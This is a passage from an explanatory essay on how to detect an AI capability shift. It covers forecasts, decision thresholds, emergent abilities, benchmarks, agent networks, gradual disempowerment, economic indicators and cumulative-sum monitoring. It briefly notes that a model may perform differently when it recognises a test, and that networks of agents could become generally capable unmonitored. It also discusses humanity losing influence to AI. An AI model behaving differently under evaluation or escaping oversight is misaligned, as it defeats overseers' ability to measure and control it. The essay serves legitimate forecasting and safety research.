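A researcher at a leading AI company had a more usable suggestion, based on METR's measurements of time horizons. The horizons seemed to be doubling about every four months, and the researcher guessed that another five doublings would bring them to 40 hours. At that rate, five doublings would take 20 months, until the spring of 2027. Anyone can check later measurements against that date to see whether progress is ahead of the forecast or behind it.

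However, one interviewee, a professional forecaster, was sceptical of red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract danger behind it, the forecaster said. A count of correct lines of code is easy to check but is only loosely related to an intelligence explosion. "AI improves itself without human help" is closer to the worry, but people could argue for years about whether it had happened. Listing several signs helps a little, because even loosely connected signs are harder to explain away than a single one.

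### A change in the growth rate

A criterion can also set a rate of growth instead of a level, like Anthropic's threshold of progress twice as fast as before. This partly avoids the sorites problem, because a growth rate can change at a definite time even if nobody can say when a level becomes high enough.

Whether a change counts as a shift depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a capability index rose by 8 points a year for five years and then by 15 points a year for two. A rise of 20 points the next year would be two and a half times as fast as in the first period but only a third faster than in the second. Whoever writes the criterion therefore has to specify which years form the baseline and how long the faster growth must last.

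A criterion written in advance also has to say what is growing, since AI can improve well before it affects the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Even a well-written criterion of this kind will miss a shift that happens at a steady pace. Machines could go from far below human ability to far above it without any change in their rate of improvement.

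### A panel's verdict

Where no single measure will do, people can agree to accept the judgement of a panel. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, and "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting events, how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median expert put the chance at 80 per cent and the date, if it did happen, at 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

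Under the panel's written definition, AGI must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, with human performance fixed at its 2025 level. Forecasts depend heavily on such details. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median dates for machines that outperform people at every task and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart.

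A panel can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the question, and its vote gives researchers a definite answer to score forecasts against. But a forecast of the vote depends on how reliable the forecaster thinks the panel is, as well as on how likely she thinks AGI is. Suppose she thinks that AGI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving by a certain date, and that the panel would recognise it 60 per cent of the time if it had arrived and wrongly announce it 10 per cent of the time if it hadn't. She should give a yes vote a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25 per cent. Someone else might give the same answer because he trusts the panel completely and thinks that AGI has a 25 per cent chance.

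A panel of experts is a poor way to detect a shift that people fail to notice, because if most members miss it, the official answer will be that nothing has happened. The vote measures whether experts recognize a shift, and it would be most informative alongside a threshold that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Researchers could then see how long the experts took to agree after machines had passed the threshold.

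### Forecasts as a record of expectations

A criterion can show whether a shift has happened, but only forecasts made beforehand can show whether it came sooner than expected. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80 per cent time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the general public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

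Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is log₂(3.4/1.5), or 1.18 doublings. Spread over the rest of the year, that implies a doubling time of about seven months. By 8 May the record had doubled 1.05 times, so nearly nine-tenths of the progress the experts expected in just over eight months happened within three weeks.

This is a real surprise, but it is easy to exaggerate. New models come out at intervals, so the record stays flat and then jumps. The survey stayed open for three days after METR published its result, so some respondents may have taken it into account. The median also doesn't show how likely the experts thought a higher figure was. If many of them thought the record had a good chance of reaching 5 hours by December, they had less reason to be surprised in May.

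Written forecasts can also show that people's expectations are inconsistent. The experts' median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only 1.2 doublings, or about nine months at the rate implied by their forecast for 2026. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown, or many of them hadn't compared their two answers.

A standard measure of how much an outcome should surprise a forecaster is −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave it. One bit is the surprise of a tossed coin landing heads. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that, in a tournament it began in 2022, superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts in the field 8.6 per cent. Those probabilities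 correspond to 5.4 and 3.5 bits, so the superforecasters should have been about as surprised as if a coin had landed heads five or six times in a row.

One such surprise is weak evidence of a shift. The tournament had 172 questions, and if perfectly calibrated forecasters gave one outcome in each a 2.3 per cent chance, about four of those outcomes should still happen. The forecasters may also have misjudged a trend that never changed. Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they could all come from one mistake.

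Forecasters can go further and record how they would interpret a result before they see it. In a small pilot with the institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. If one of those conditions later holds, they will already have said what they thought it would mean for the pace of progress.

### Deciding whether to act

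Suppose a research group has written its criterion and now gets a signal that a shift has happened. Before the signal, it had put the chance of a shift at 1 per cent. The signal appears in 90 per cent of cases with a shift and in 5 per cent of cases without one. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 such cases.

| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No shift | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
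| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The signal is right in 90 of the 585 cases in which it appears, so the probability of a shift is about 15 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

The signal is fairly accurate, but shifts are so rare that most alarms are false. If a second signal with the same error rates also gave an alarm, the probability of a real shift would rise to 77 per cent, provided that the two signals' errors were independent. The errors of two benchmarks would not be independent if a model could pass both with the same trick.

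Whether 15 per cent is enough to act on depends on what the mistakes cost. Let C be the cost of a needless response, and L the loss that acting would have avoided if the shift were real. If the probability of a shift is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and waiting has an expected cost of pL. Acting is therefore better when

p > C/(C + L).

If L is twenty times C, the threshold for responding is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The group should respond to the signal even though it is probably false. Before the signal, when the probability of a shift was 1 per cent, it should have waited. Over the 10,000 cases, responding to every signal would lead to losses of 495C from false alarms and 200C from missed shifts, a total of 695C. The total would be 2,000C if the group never responded and 9,900C if it responded in every case.

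Some people object that the probabilities are guesses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past cases to count and no accepted theory to derive a figure from. The 1 per cent in the example has the same weakness. But declining to act also requires a judgement, that the probability is too low to justify acting, and the decision may not require an exact figure. In the example, the group should respond if its initial estimate was above about 0.3 per cent. If the estimate was 0.1 per cent, the signal would raise it to less than 2 per cent, and the group should wait. The objection is therefore serious when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of 0.3 per cent, as they easily could for an unprecedented event.

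The values chosen for L and C can be abused too. Someone who sets L at a million times C can justify a response to almost any rumour. In an extreme version that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward. One safeguard is to count in L only the losses that the response would prevent, which may be a small part of the total harm.

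Others think that advocates of early action underestimate C. One company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues argued that AI might reach a supposedly alarming threshold without much happening, in which case a ban would have blocked useful progress for nothing. Marcus is concerned about a different kind of expensive response, saying that society has bet about a trillion dollars on the premise that AGI is close. False alarms can also make people less willing to respond to the next alarm, a harm that is easy to overlook when considering a single case.

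*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defends preparing for unlikely AI events by comparing them with national security threats, noting that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The report recommends contingency plans with concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. The comparison supports planning better than it supports drastic action, because a plan costs far less than a mobilisation.

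The group can apply the rule to each possible response separately. At a probability of 15 per cent, it should repeat the test at once, because doing so has almost no downside. If halting a project would do a fifth as much harm as the loss it might prevent, the threshold for halting is 1/6, or about 17 per cent, so the group should wait for the second result.

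## Choosing what to watch

A written criterion works only if someone is measuring the right thing. Most accounts of AI progress rely on headline scores, such as a model's accuracy on a benchmark or its place on a capability index. Some shifts would hardly change these scores. They might be hidden by averaging, or they might occur in interactions among AI systems or between machines and people, which tests of a single model cannot detect.

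### Inside a training run

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Engineers track the average loss during training. It usually falls smoothly, but a single ability can appear much more suddenly.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how both can be true. They assume that knowledge and skills come in separate units, that a model either has a unit or lacks it, and that it learns the most widely useful units first. Suppose the kth most useful skill matters for a share p_k of the text, where p_k is proportional to k^−(α+1). Each skill the model still lacks raises the average loss in proportion to its share. Adding up the shares of all the skills after the nth gives approximately

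L(n) = a + c · n^−α,

where a is the loss that no amount of learning removes and c is a constant. The curve is smooth even though every skill arrives all at once.

For example, suppose α is 1 and the loss is 1 on text that requires a missing skill and 0 on all other text.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Loss where skill 10 matters | Loss where skill 50 matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0639 | 1 | 1 |
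| 10 | 0.0579 | 0 | 1 |
| 49 | 0.0123 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.0120 | 0 | 0 |

Learning skill 50 lowers the average loss by only 2 per cent, too little to notice on a chart, but it removes all the loss on text that needs the skill.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task made of 500 puzzles, some of which came up far more often than others. In each puzzle, a network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to work out whether three particular positions held an odd or even number of ones. On any one puzzle, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

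In real language, though, the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that most predictions draw on several skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory predicts well how loss falls as models get larger but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. The theory shows how a smooth average can hide jumps, but it isn't an established account of how language models learn.

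*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of jumps in small language models. It studied models of five sizes, each trained ten times from different random starting points. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the correct next number stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and in some of the smaller models it never came.

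Baherwani and colleagues also copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. These patterns determine how much weight a model gives to each earlier token. This recovered most of the improvement, so something inside the model had changed. However, the largest model had only 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The later checkpoints were also 1,000 steps apart, so a change spread over several hundred steps would still have looked like a jump.

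To catch such a jump, researchers can test each checkpoint for a specific ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure of how well a model uses earlier text. It is the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. The subtraction removes most of the effect of the model's general competence and leaves what the model gains from the extra context. In one set of models, this score changed abruptly while the models were learning to continue repeated sequences, but the total loss showed only a small bump.

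A test of this kind finds only the abilities that somebody thought of testing. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need a list of abilities. It groups examples on which the loss falls at the same time, since these probably depend on the same skill. One example may need several skills, so the method also divides each change in loss among different directions in the model's parameter space. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by loss alone separated the digit positions, and the full method also picked out carrying a digit. A person still has to examine each group to work out what the skill is.

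In some small models trained on arithmetic, the mechanism that solves new problems grows gradually while test scores stay near chance, so measuring it could warn researchers before the ability appears. Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all such demonstrations are retrospective. Researchers studied the finished mechanism first and then looked for its beginnings in saved checkpoints, which is much easier than recognising an unknown mechanism as it forms.

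One recent attempt did make its predictions in advance. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points. The time at which a simple internal mechanism formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models would gain a more complex ability. The mechanism typically formed 975 steps before the ability, or about 15 per cent of training. Howe then designed an artificial language in which the mechanism was useful on its own. In ten runs where the models could not gain the complex ability, the mechanism formed every time. Requiring a second sign as well removed these false alarms. This is a preprint by a single author about very small models, so the work needs repeating, but other proposed warning signs should have to pass the same kind of test.

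### Jumps that come from the scoring

Researchers first became interested in sudden abilities when they compared models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these apparent jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers.

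Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

accuracy = p^L,

while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). As p rises steadily, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but accuracy on a long answer stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

A well-known result on three-digit addition shows how much this can matter. The first two columns of the table come from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). The last column, the cube root of the second, is the accuracy per digit if every answer has three equally difficult digits.

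| Parameters | Whole answers correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The jump from 8 to 80 per cent looks dramatic partly because the largest model was more than 13 times the size of the middle one. Accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling in size between the first two models and by 13 points per doubling after that. On this reconstruction, progress was slowing slightly.

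Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on a large collection of tasks appeared under just two ways of scoring. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model gave the correct option the highest probability. When they rescored one family of models by the probability given to the correct option, the sudden jumps in performance disappeared. When they gave some models more arithmetic questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the task did better than chance.

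Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can be misleading too. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also cite work in which jumps persisted under smoother scoring. In one study, performance on two exam-style benchmarks rose sharply once a model's loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers scored the probability of the correct choice.

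*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. When researchers trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, the results fell into two clusters, successes and failures, even under continuous scoring. According to Berti and colleagues, the probability of success rose smoothly with model size. Someone who trains one model of each size may therefore see a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on luck.

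A statistical analysis of thousands of public models also supports gradual change, finding no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This doesn't rule out jumps in single models, because averaging over many models can hide them just as averaging over many skills does.

By 2026 the original objection was still accepted as a warning, but not as a complete explanation. Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but note that others appear in continuous measures and inside models during a single training run. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in how a model works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable new abilities are. The complexity scientist David Krakauer and his co-authors think that accuracy curves, whether smooth or abrupt, cannot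 settle the matter, and that researchers need to find an internal mechanism that explains the ability.

An observer can use both kinds of scoring without waiting for the debate to end. A program with one wrong character may not run, so users care about the proportion of programs that fully work, and that proportion really can jump. Partial credit is more useful for predicting the jump. Scores also depend on how models are prompted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance rose sharply once researchers prompted models to work step by step. If nobody had tried that prompt, the models would still have had the ability, but the scores would not have shown it.

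### Tests with no room left

As a score approaches 100 per cent, equal gains in ability add less and less to it. A common way to model a test relates the chance of a correct answer to the difference between the ability θ of the person or machine and the difficulty b of the question:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

If ability rises from b to b + 2, the expected score goes from 50 to 88 per cent. An equal rise from b + 4 to b + 6 takes it only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent, or about three more correct answers on a test of 200 questions. Mistakes in the answer key make improvement at this level even harder to detect. If 2 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect solver scores 98 per cent, and a model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong answers.

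The same curve flattens at the bottom, so a test that is far too hard also hides progress. Scores below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026 could not have shown whether one model was much better than another at solving unfamiliar games.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report largely drafted by language models under the direction of RAND researchers, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Berti and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 96.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Later models could be much better at mathematics and still gain less than four points on it.

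When a test becomes too easy, researchers can switch to a harder one, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. To link them, researchers can give both tests to the same models. Flynn found similar data for IQ tests, in tables of scores from people who had taken both an old test and a new one. Researchers have to collect the paired scores before the old test saturates, because afterwards it is little help in measuring how much better one model is than another.

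Models may also have seen the questions during training, so a rising score could reflect memory. The RAND report recommends benchmarks with new questions every month, questions generated during the test, and private question sets that few people can access. But if one month's questions are easier than the previous month's, scores will rise even if the models have not improved. A system may also perform differently when it recognises a test.

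### General ability spread across many systems

Every measure so far tests one model at a time. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence might first arise in a network of AI agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They call this a patchwork AGI.

One example is a group of AI agents producing a financial report. The first agent plans the work and asks a second to find company filings and market news. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first puts the results together. No agent could have produced the report by itself. Companies have reason to build such groups because the most powerful model is expensive and a cheap specialist is often good enough for a task. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find one another and pass on work.

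A company that trains a single very capable model can test it before release, but there might be nobody testing the network of agents. Its abilities might grow slowly as agents join, or suddenly if someone introduced a better program for distributing tasks. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think a patchwork AGI might not be recognised immediately. Vinge had imagined something similar in his 2008 article *Signs of the Singularity*, which included the internet, together with its users and computers, among the routes to superhuman intelligence.

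Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for networks of agents that routinely solve tasks no single member could solve, in enough fields to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks the best groups of agents can complete and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They would also map which agents communicate, because a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information might be turning into the core of a more general system.

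A map of messages would be easy to misread. Agents that send each other thousands of invoices form a dense, stable cluster without being able to do anything new, while a capable group might exchange only a few short messages. People can also supply abilities that the agents lack. If the agents in the financial example pass every difficult judgement to an accountant, the network's success is partly due to her work.

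A fair test of the requirement that no member could solve the task alone would give the single agent and the network the same computing budget and the same tools. Suppose four agents working together solve 60 tasks out of 100, and the best of them solves 30 alone. The four agents also use more computing than one. If the best agent solves 58 tasks when it has the whole group's computing budget, collaboration has added almost nothing.

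The patchwork AGI is still a hypothesis about future networks, and there are almost no ways to detect one. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes a design for an economy of AI agents, acknowledges that the design monitors agents singly and in pairs but cannot spot a group that is becoming generally capable. Outsiders would find such a group even harder to detect, because they could not see the traffic inside a private company.

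### Decisions passing from people to machines

A shift can also happen without any new ability, if people hand over more and more of their thinking to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could eventually leave humanity with no real influence over its future, even if AI never improved suddenly and no AI system tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and make decisions. Institutions that neglect people for too long therefore do badly. If AI could do all this work more cheaply, the need for people would disappear. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and firms that insisted on human decisions would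 lose business to firms that did not. They add that losing influence in one area would make it harder for people to resist losing it in others, because companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

People might not notice the change because their lives could be getting better. Incomes might rise through investments or government payments while people's share of economic decisions shrank. The usual statistics would then show a booming economy. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that people struggle to appreciate how much institutions depend on human work because nobody has seen institutions that don't.

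Some existing statistics can serve as indicators. In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. A large, lasting fall in both would be a warning. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend new measures, such as AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital, and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

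The share of income going to pay could fall because house rents had risen or a few firms had gained a monopoly. It could also stay high while people lost control, if well-paid managers only approved what a machine recommended. Counting the decisions that people sign would not reveal this. A bank could learn more by slipping deliberately bad recommendations into a loan officer's queue, with a check to stop any of those loans from going through. If she caught 80 out of 100 one year and only 30 three years later, much of the judgement would have passed to the machine, even though she still signed every loan.

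One difficulty is that the argument requires AI to become better than people at nearly everything institutions depend on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still essential to many kinds of work, they would keep much of their bargaining power. Another objection is that people would surely notice losing their jobs and vote for a remedy while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that votes might count for less by then, but this depends on the economy changing faster than politics responds. They argue that this is possible, not that it is likely by any particular date.

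It is also unclear whether power would pass to machines or to the people who own them. Either would reduce most people's influence, and a fall in the share of income that comes from work would not show which had happened. To find out, an observer would have to check whether the owners could still overrule the machines, and whether they ever did.

### Signs in the economy

A large enough shift in intelligence should eventually change what an economy can produce. In 1993 Vinge expected machines to take over increasingly high-level work as the singularity approached. His 2008 article distinguished five routes to it: artificial intelligence, closer links between people and computers, biological improvements to the brain, the internet together with its users, and networks of tiny processors built into everyday objects. An observer who watched only for mass unemployment could easily miss a route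 that made workers more capable instead of replacing them.

The economist William Nordhaus devised more exact tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a working paper from 2015 that a journal published in 2021. He reasoned that rapid progress in computing can only make the whole economy's growth accelerate without limit if computers and other capital can readily replace labour. In a standard model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is

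A · (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where K is capital, L is labour, A is a constant and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose capital receives 40 per cent of income and the amount of capital per worker quadruples. If σ is 2, capital's share rises to 57 per cent. If σ is 0.5, it falls to 14 per cent, because labour has become the scarce ingredient that everything else needs. The direction in which capital's share moves is therefore informative before growth has taken off.

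Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative. For example, productivity growth was not speeding up. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in all capital were both rising, as the theory requires, but so slowly that extrapolating the trends put a singularity roughly a century away. He used data from before today's language models, so his tests are now more useful than his results. Rerunning them every few years would take little effort.

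Financial markets could in principle give a much earlier sign, because investors act on what they expect. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors believed transformative AI was near, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. A simple version of the reasoning uses the equation

r = ρ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth in people's spending, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The term ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including any chance that they won't be alive to enjoy their savings. With ρ at 1 per cent and γ at 1, expected growth of 2 per cent a year gives an interest rate of 3 per cent. If people expect growth of 10 per cent, the rate is 11 per cent, since they have little reason to save for a future in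 which they will be rich anyway. If they instead expect a 10 per cent chance each year that AI will kill everyone, ρ rises to about 11 per cent and the rate to 13 per cent. Hope and fear therefore push rates the same way.

Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2 per cent at the time, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades. But rates can also rise because governments borrow more or companies borrow to build data centres. Rates also do not always respond to AI as this reasoning suggests. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi reported in 2025 that long-term yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. In their simple model, this meant investors had lowered either their growth expectations or the probability they gave to extreme outcomes.

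More fundamentally, interest rates, like a panel's verdict, measure what people believe, so low rates are evidence against a coming transformation only to the extent that investors are good at foreseeing one.

Output and productivity don't depend on anyone's beliefs about AI, but they may lag far behind what AI can do. Tomašev and colleagues mention the productivity J-curve, a pattern in which measured productivity dips before it rises. Suppose a firm takes 10 of its 100 workers off production for a year to redesign its work around a new technology. Output falls by about a tenth even though the firm is building something valuable. The delay can last decades. American companies opened their first central power stations in the early 1880s, but factory productivity didn't rise sharply until the 1920s, after firms had rebuilt their factories around electric motors.

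Even rapid adoption of AI may not cause a clear break in national growth figures. Noahpinion argues that a technology usually has little effect on a particular use until it is good enough to adopt, and that productivity in that use then rises quickly for a short time. If AI halves the cost of tasks that make up 5 per cent of the economy, the result is a one-time saving of 2.5 per cent of total costs. Spread over five years, that is half a per cent a year, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary booms and recessions. A series of such changes could keep national growth slightly higher for decades with no clear date when it took off. Figures for particular occupations and industries should show the effects sooner, provided someone collects them separately.

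Because of these lags, weak economic growth is poor evidence that AI ability has not changed. Strong growth would be better evidence of a change, though an observer would still have to rule out other causes, such as cheap energy or a recovery from recession.

| Place | Instrument | Likely delay | Main way of being misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Tests of specific abilities at each checkpoint | Hours or days, if the right test exists | The scoring creates or hides a jump |
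| Benchmarks | Harder tests that overlap with the old ones | Months, until a harder test is ready | Scores near 0 or 100 per cent, or questions seen in training |
| Networks of agents | Comparison with the best single agent on the same budget | Unknown, as no working monitor exists | Extra computing or human help looks like collective ability |
| Human decisions | Planted errors and income from work | Months for planted errors, years for income | People approve decisions they no longer make |
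| Productivity | National and industry statistics | Years or decades | Slow adoption, or growth with another cause |
| Interest rates | Long-term real rates | Short if investors recognise the shift, otherwise unlimited | Government borrowing, or investors who are wrong |

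## Telling an acceleration from steady growth as the data come in

Whichever instrument an observer uses, its readings will vary for reasons other than a shift, so one unusually good month is weak evidence of one. Checking again every month raises the chance of a false alarm. A standard test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when run once will give at least one about 19 per cent of the time when run at ten evenly spaced points as the data build up. If the observer keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually. Ongoing monitoring therefore needs a method designed for repeated testing.

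### Adding up small surprises

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published such a method for factories that wanted to know when a machine had gone out of adjustment. To watch for a rise, an observer expresses each reading x_t as a number of standard deviations above the baseline. She then keeps a running total, the cumulative sum, which starts at zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k).

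She raises the alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h, which the software maker JMP calls the decision interval. Subtracting k each time stops ordinary variation from building up. The total never falls below zero, so a run of poor readings before a change cannot delay the alarm for long.

The translator who started dictating on 1 March can use this method. Her baseline is eight pages a day, and dictation raises her average to ten. Suppose her daily output has a standard deviation of two pages, and she sets k at 0.5 and h at 4.

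| Day | Pages | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | 8.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 26 February | 6.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 27 February | 10.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 28 February | 8.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 March | 10.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 March | 9.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 March | 12.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 March | 9.8 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 5 March | 7.8 | −0.1 | 2.7 |
| 6 March | 11.2 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 7 March | 10.4 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

The alarm comes on 7 March, her seventh day of dictating, although no single day stood out. Her best day, 12.2 pages, was only 2.1 standard deviations above the baseline, which would happen by chance about once in 56 days. An alarm that required one day at three standard deviations would not have gone off yet.

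SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software, lists the average run length of such schemes, which is the expected number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. These are the figures for k = 0.5.

| h | Readings per false alarm | Readings to find a shift of half a standard deviation | Readings to find a shift of one standard deviation |
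|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 17 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 335 | 27 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 38 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 51 | 12.4 |

An observer who also watches for falls keeps a second sum for them, which doubles her rate of false alarms to about one every 168 readings at h = 4.

For the larger shift, raising h by 1 is worthwhile. It delays detection by only two readings, because the sum climbs by an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with each reading, and it makes false alarms nearly three times as rare. The smaller shift is harder to detect because its average of 0.5 exactly cancels k, so the sum has no upward trend and crosses the limit only by chance.

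An observer who cares about small shifts can choose a smaller k. With k at 0.25 and h at 8, she needs 29 readings to find a shift of half a standard deviation, about as many as with the translator's settings, but she gets a false alarm only every 737 readings instead of every 335. She needs 11 readings instead of 8 to find the larger shift, so she has to decide beforehand what size of change she most wants to catch.

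The delay depends on how often readings arrive. The translator gets one every day, but someone who follows AI through one leading model a quarter would need about two years to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and nearly seven years to detect a shift half that size.

These averages are also optimistic because, as SigmaXL, another software maker, notes, they assume a known mean and standard deviation. Suppose the translator's true average before March was nine pages and she thought it was eight. Every reading would look half a standard deviation too high, and she could expect a false alarm after about 27 readings instead of 335. A baseline drawn from a handful of early AI models could easily be wrong by that much. The number of readings before a false alarm also varies widely around the average. Even with a correct baseline and no change, there is roughly a one-in-four chance of an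 alarm within the first 100 readings.

The figures also assume that each reading is independent of the one before. iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, a summary of the international standard for cumulative sums, lists dependence between readings as a special situation, but it is normal in AI. Models released around the same time share methods, and a benchmark that overstates the ability of one company's model will probably do the same for its successor. These persistent errors push the sum in one direction for several readings and cause more false alarms than the table shows.

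### Why slow history is hard to read

Economic growth gives only one reading a year, and the changes are often small compared with the noise. Suppose a country's growth rises permanently from 0.2 to 1 per cent a year, a difference of 0.8 points. Growth also varies by chance from year to year, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each year's variation is independent of the last. Average growth over n years then has a standard error of 3/√n points. An observer who knows the old rate exactly, and who wants to see a difference of two standard errors, needs

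0.8 = 2 × 3/√n, so n = 4 × 9/0.64 ≈ 56 years.

Even then she has only a 50% chance of detecting the change, because half the time random variation will put the measured average below the true one. For an 80% chance she needs about 113 years. If she doesn't know the old rate and has to estimate it from an equally long period before the change, the number of years she needs doubles in each case. A statistician at the start of the Industrial Revolution, even with perfect records, could have died long before there was enough data to confirm an acceleration.

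The wait is inversely proportional to the square of the change in growth. If growth rose by 3.2 points, four times as much, the wait would fall from 56 years to three and a half. Data from nine regions with unrelated ups and downs would cut the 56 years to about six, but regions of one country share wars and bad weather, so the real reduction would be smaller.

If every chance gain or loss in output is permanent, more frequent figures would not make the estimate of average growth more accurate, because the best estimate depends only on output at the start and end of the period. Monthly figures in between would still show how noisy growth is.

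The assumption that makes the wait so long is that the country never recovers from a bad year. Suppose instead that output varies around a steady path, so that a poor harvest lowers one year's figure and the next year returns to normal. Growth rates can look just as erratic as before, with the same standard deviation of 3 points. But the observer can now fit a straight line to the logarithm of output. The standard error of its slope is approximately

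σ√(12/n³),

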